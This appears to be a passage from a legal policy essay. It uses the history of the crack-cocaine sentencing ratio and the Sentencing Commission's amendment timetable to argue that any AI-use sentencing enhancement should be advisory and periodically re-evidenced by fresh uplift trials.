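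The mistake was hard to undo partly because the U.S. Sentencing Commission had copied it into its own guideline. The law set only two threshold quantities for each drug, but the Commission applied the ratio to every quantity instead of relying on its usual study of past sentences. As a result, crack sentences were three to six times as long as those for the same weight of powder. About 85% of federal crack defendants were Black. Congress had meant to target serious and major traffickers, but by the Commission's count, two thirds of federal crack defendants were street-level dealers.

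In 1995 the Commission tried to treat the two drugs equally, and Congress rejected the amendment. The Commission recommended a ratio of 5 to 1 in 1997 and no more than 20 to 1 in 2002, but Congress did not act on either proposal. In 2007 the Commission lowered the crack guideline by two levels, which it called only a partial remedy.

Judges had meanwhile begun to disagree with the ratio openly. Derrick Kimbrough pleaded guilty to dealing in crack and powder and possessing a gun. His guideline range was 228 to 270 months, but would have been 97 to 106 if all the cocaine had been powder. The judge thought the crack guideline unjust and imposed 180 months, the lowest sentence the law allowed. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sentence in December 2007, largely because the Commission had not based the crack guideline on data and had later criticized it. In *Spears v. United States*, the U.S.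 Supreme Court (2009) confirmed that a judge could reject the ratio purely on policy grounds.

Congress reduced the ratio to 18 to 1 in the Fair Sentencing Act of 2010, 24 years after adopting it and 15 years after the Commission first tried to remove it from the guidelines.

Uplift trials are much better evidence than Congress had in 1986, but even a good estimate can become outdated, and the form of the rule determines how easily anyone can correct it. The judge in Kimbrough's case could go below the guideline range but not below the statutory minimum. An estimate of AI's danger therefore belongs, if anywhere, in an advisory guideline, not a mandatory minimum.

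### The amendment timetable

The U.S. Sentencing Commission must send amendments to Congress by May 1, and they usually take effect on November 1. In the last cycle, the Commission published its first proposals on December 19, 2025, held hearings in February and March, and sent the amendments to Congress on April 30, according to its *Federal Register Notice* (2026). The fastest changes took more than eight months from proposal to effect, and those proposed in December took more than ten.

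Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial shows how old the evidence behind a rule could be. It came out too late for the December proposals. If the Commission had taken it up in the next cycle, the dates would have been roughly these:

| Step | Date | Months after the trial ended |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the trial | February 2026 | 6 |
| Proposed amendment | December 2026 | 16 |
| Deadline for sending it to Congress | May 1, 2027 | 20 |
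| Amendment takes effect | November 1, 2027 | 26 |

Under *Peugh v. United States*, a 2013 Supreme Court decision, a judge can't apply a harsher sentencing guideline to a crime committed before the guideline took effect. The enhancement would therefore apply only to crimes committed from November 2027 onward, when the models tested in the trial would be more than two years old. November 2028 is more realistic, because the Commission's priorities for this cycle don't include AI.

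AI caught up with human experts at phishing in about a year, so a rule based on the first phishing experiment could have been outdated before it took effect.

The delay also occurs outside AI. The amendment on machine-gun devices took effect more than 15 months after the Department's July 2024 letter. That delay did little harm because the devices worked the same way throughout. Congress can shorten the process, as it did in 2010 when it gave the Commission 90 days to conform the guidelines to the new crack law. But a faster procedure would leave less time for public comment, and speed was part of the problem in 1986.

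### Ways to keep a rule current

To keep an outdated rule from staying in force, the Commission could adopt an AI enhancement for three years and renew it only if new trials still supported it. The Washington Legal Foundation has accepted a weaker version of this idea, "planned obsolescence", in exchange for a rule that names AI.

An expiry date creates two practical problems. Judges normally use the guidelines in force on the day of sentencing, so defense lawyers would try to delay hearings until the enhancement lapsed. The Commission might also be unable to renew a rule that still made sense. It had too few members to adopt any amendments from 2019 to 2022, and an enhancement due to expire in those years would have lapsed even if the evidence still supported it.

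A list of covered uses would keep the judge's task simple. It might include cloning a real person's voice to deceive someone, or having an AI agent break into a network. But offenders can switch to a use that isn't on the list, and the Commission would need a full amendment cycle to add it. Drug sentencing has the same problem. In a 2024 letter, the Justice Department had to ask the Commission to add the main chemicals used to make fentanyl to its tables. A list is still better than a rule covering any use of AI, because the Commission would have to explain why each listed use is dangerous.

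The law already requires the U.S. Sentencing Commission to review its guidelines periodically, but a review based on how often judges apply a provision can miss one that is outdated. According to its *2026 Amendment Simplification* (2026), the Commission chose the 26 provisions it deleted that year by checking how often judges had applied 298 enhancements and other specific offense characteristics. An outdated AI enhancement would pass this test because judges would apply it more often as more offenders used AI, even if it no longer identified the more dangerous crimes.

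A useful review would instead repeat the uplift trials with current models and a current baseline. This would be much harder than updating the loss table. The Washington Legal Foundation wants the Commission to adjust that table for inflation every year, and official price figures make the calculation easy. There are no official figures for uplift, and someone would have to pay for new trials.

The remaining safeguard is that judges can disagree with a guideline. In *Kimbrough*, the Supreme Court suggested that appeals courts might look more closely when a judge rejects a guideline in an ordinary case purely on policy grounds. Rejecting the crack guideline didn't call for that closer review because the Commission had not used its normal methods to write the guideline. An AI enhancement based on careful trials would therefore probably be harder to reject than one that Congress had ordered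 without evidence.

Judges could use this freedom sensibly only if the U.S. Sentencing Commission published its reasons, including the trials it relied on, the models and baseline they used, and the size of the effect. The Commission's current priorities include reviewing which supporting analyses it should conduct and publish.

The usual objection to this freedom is that similar defendants will receive different sentences depending on the judge. The government made this argument in *Kimbrough*, and the Court accepted that advisory guidelines would produce some inconsistency. With AI, judges would also have to decide whether an old uplift trial still applied to new models, a scientific dispute that the rule was supposed to keep out of the courtroom. But that dispute would be about the rule rather than one defendant, so defense lawyers could use a single good reanalysis of the uplift trial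 in every case under the same enhancement.
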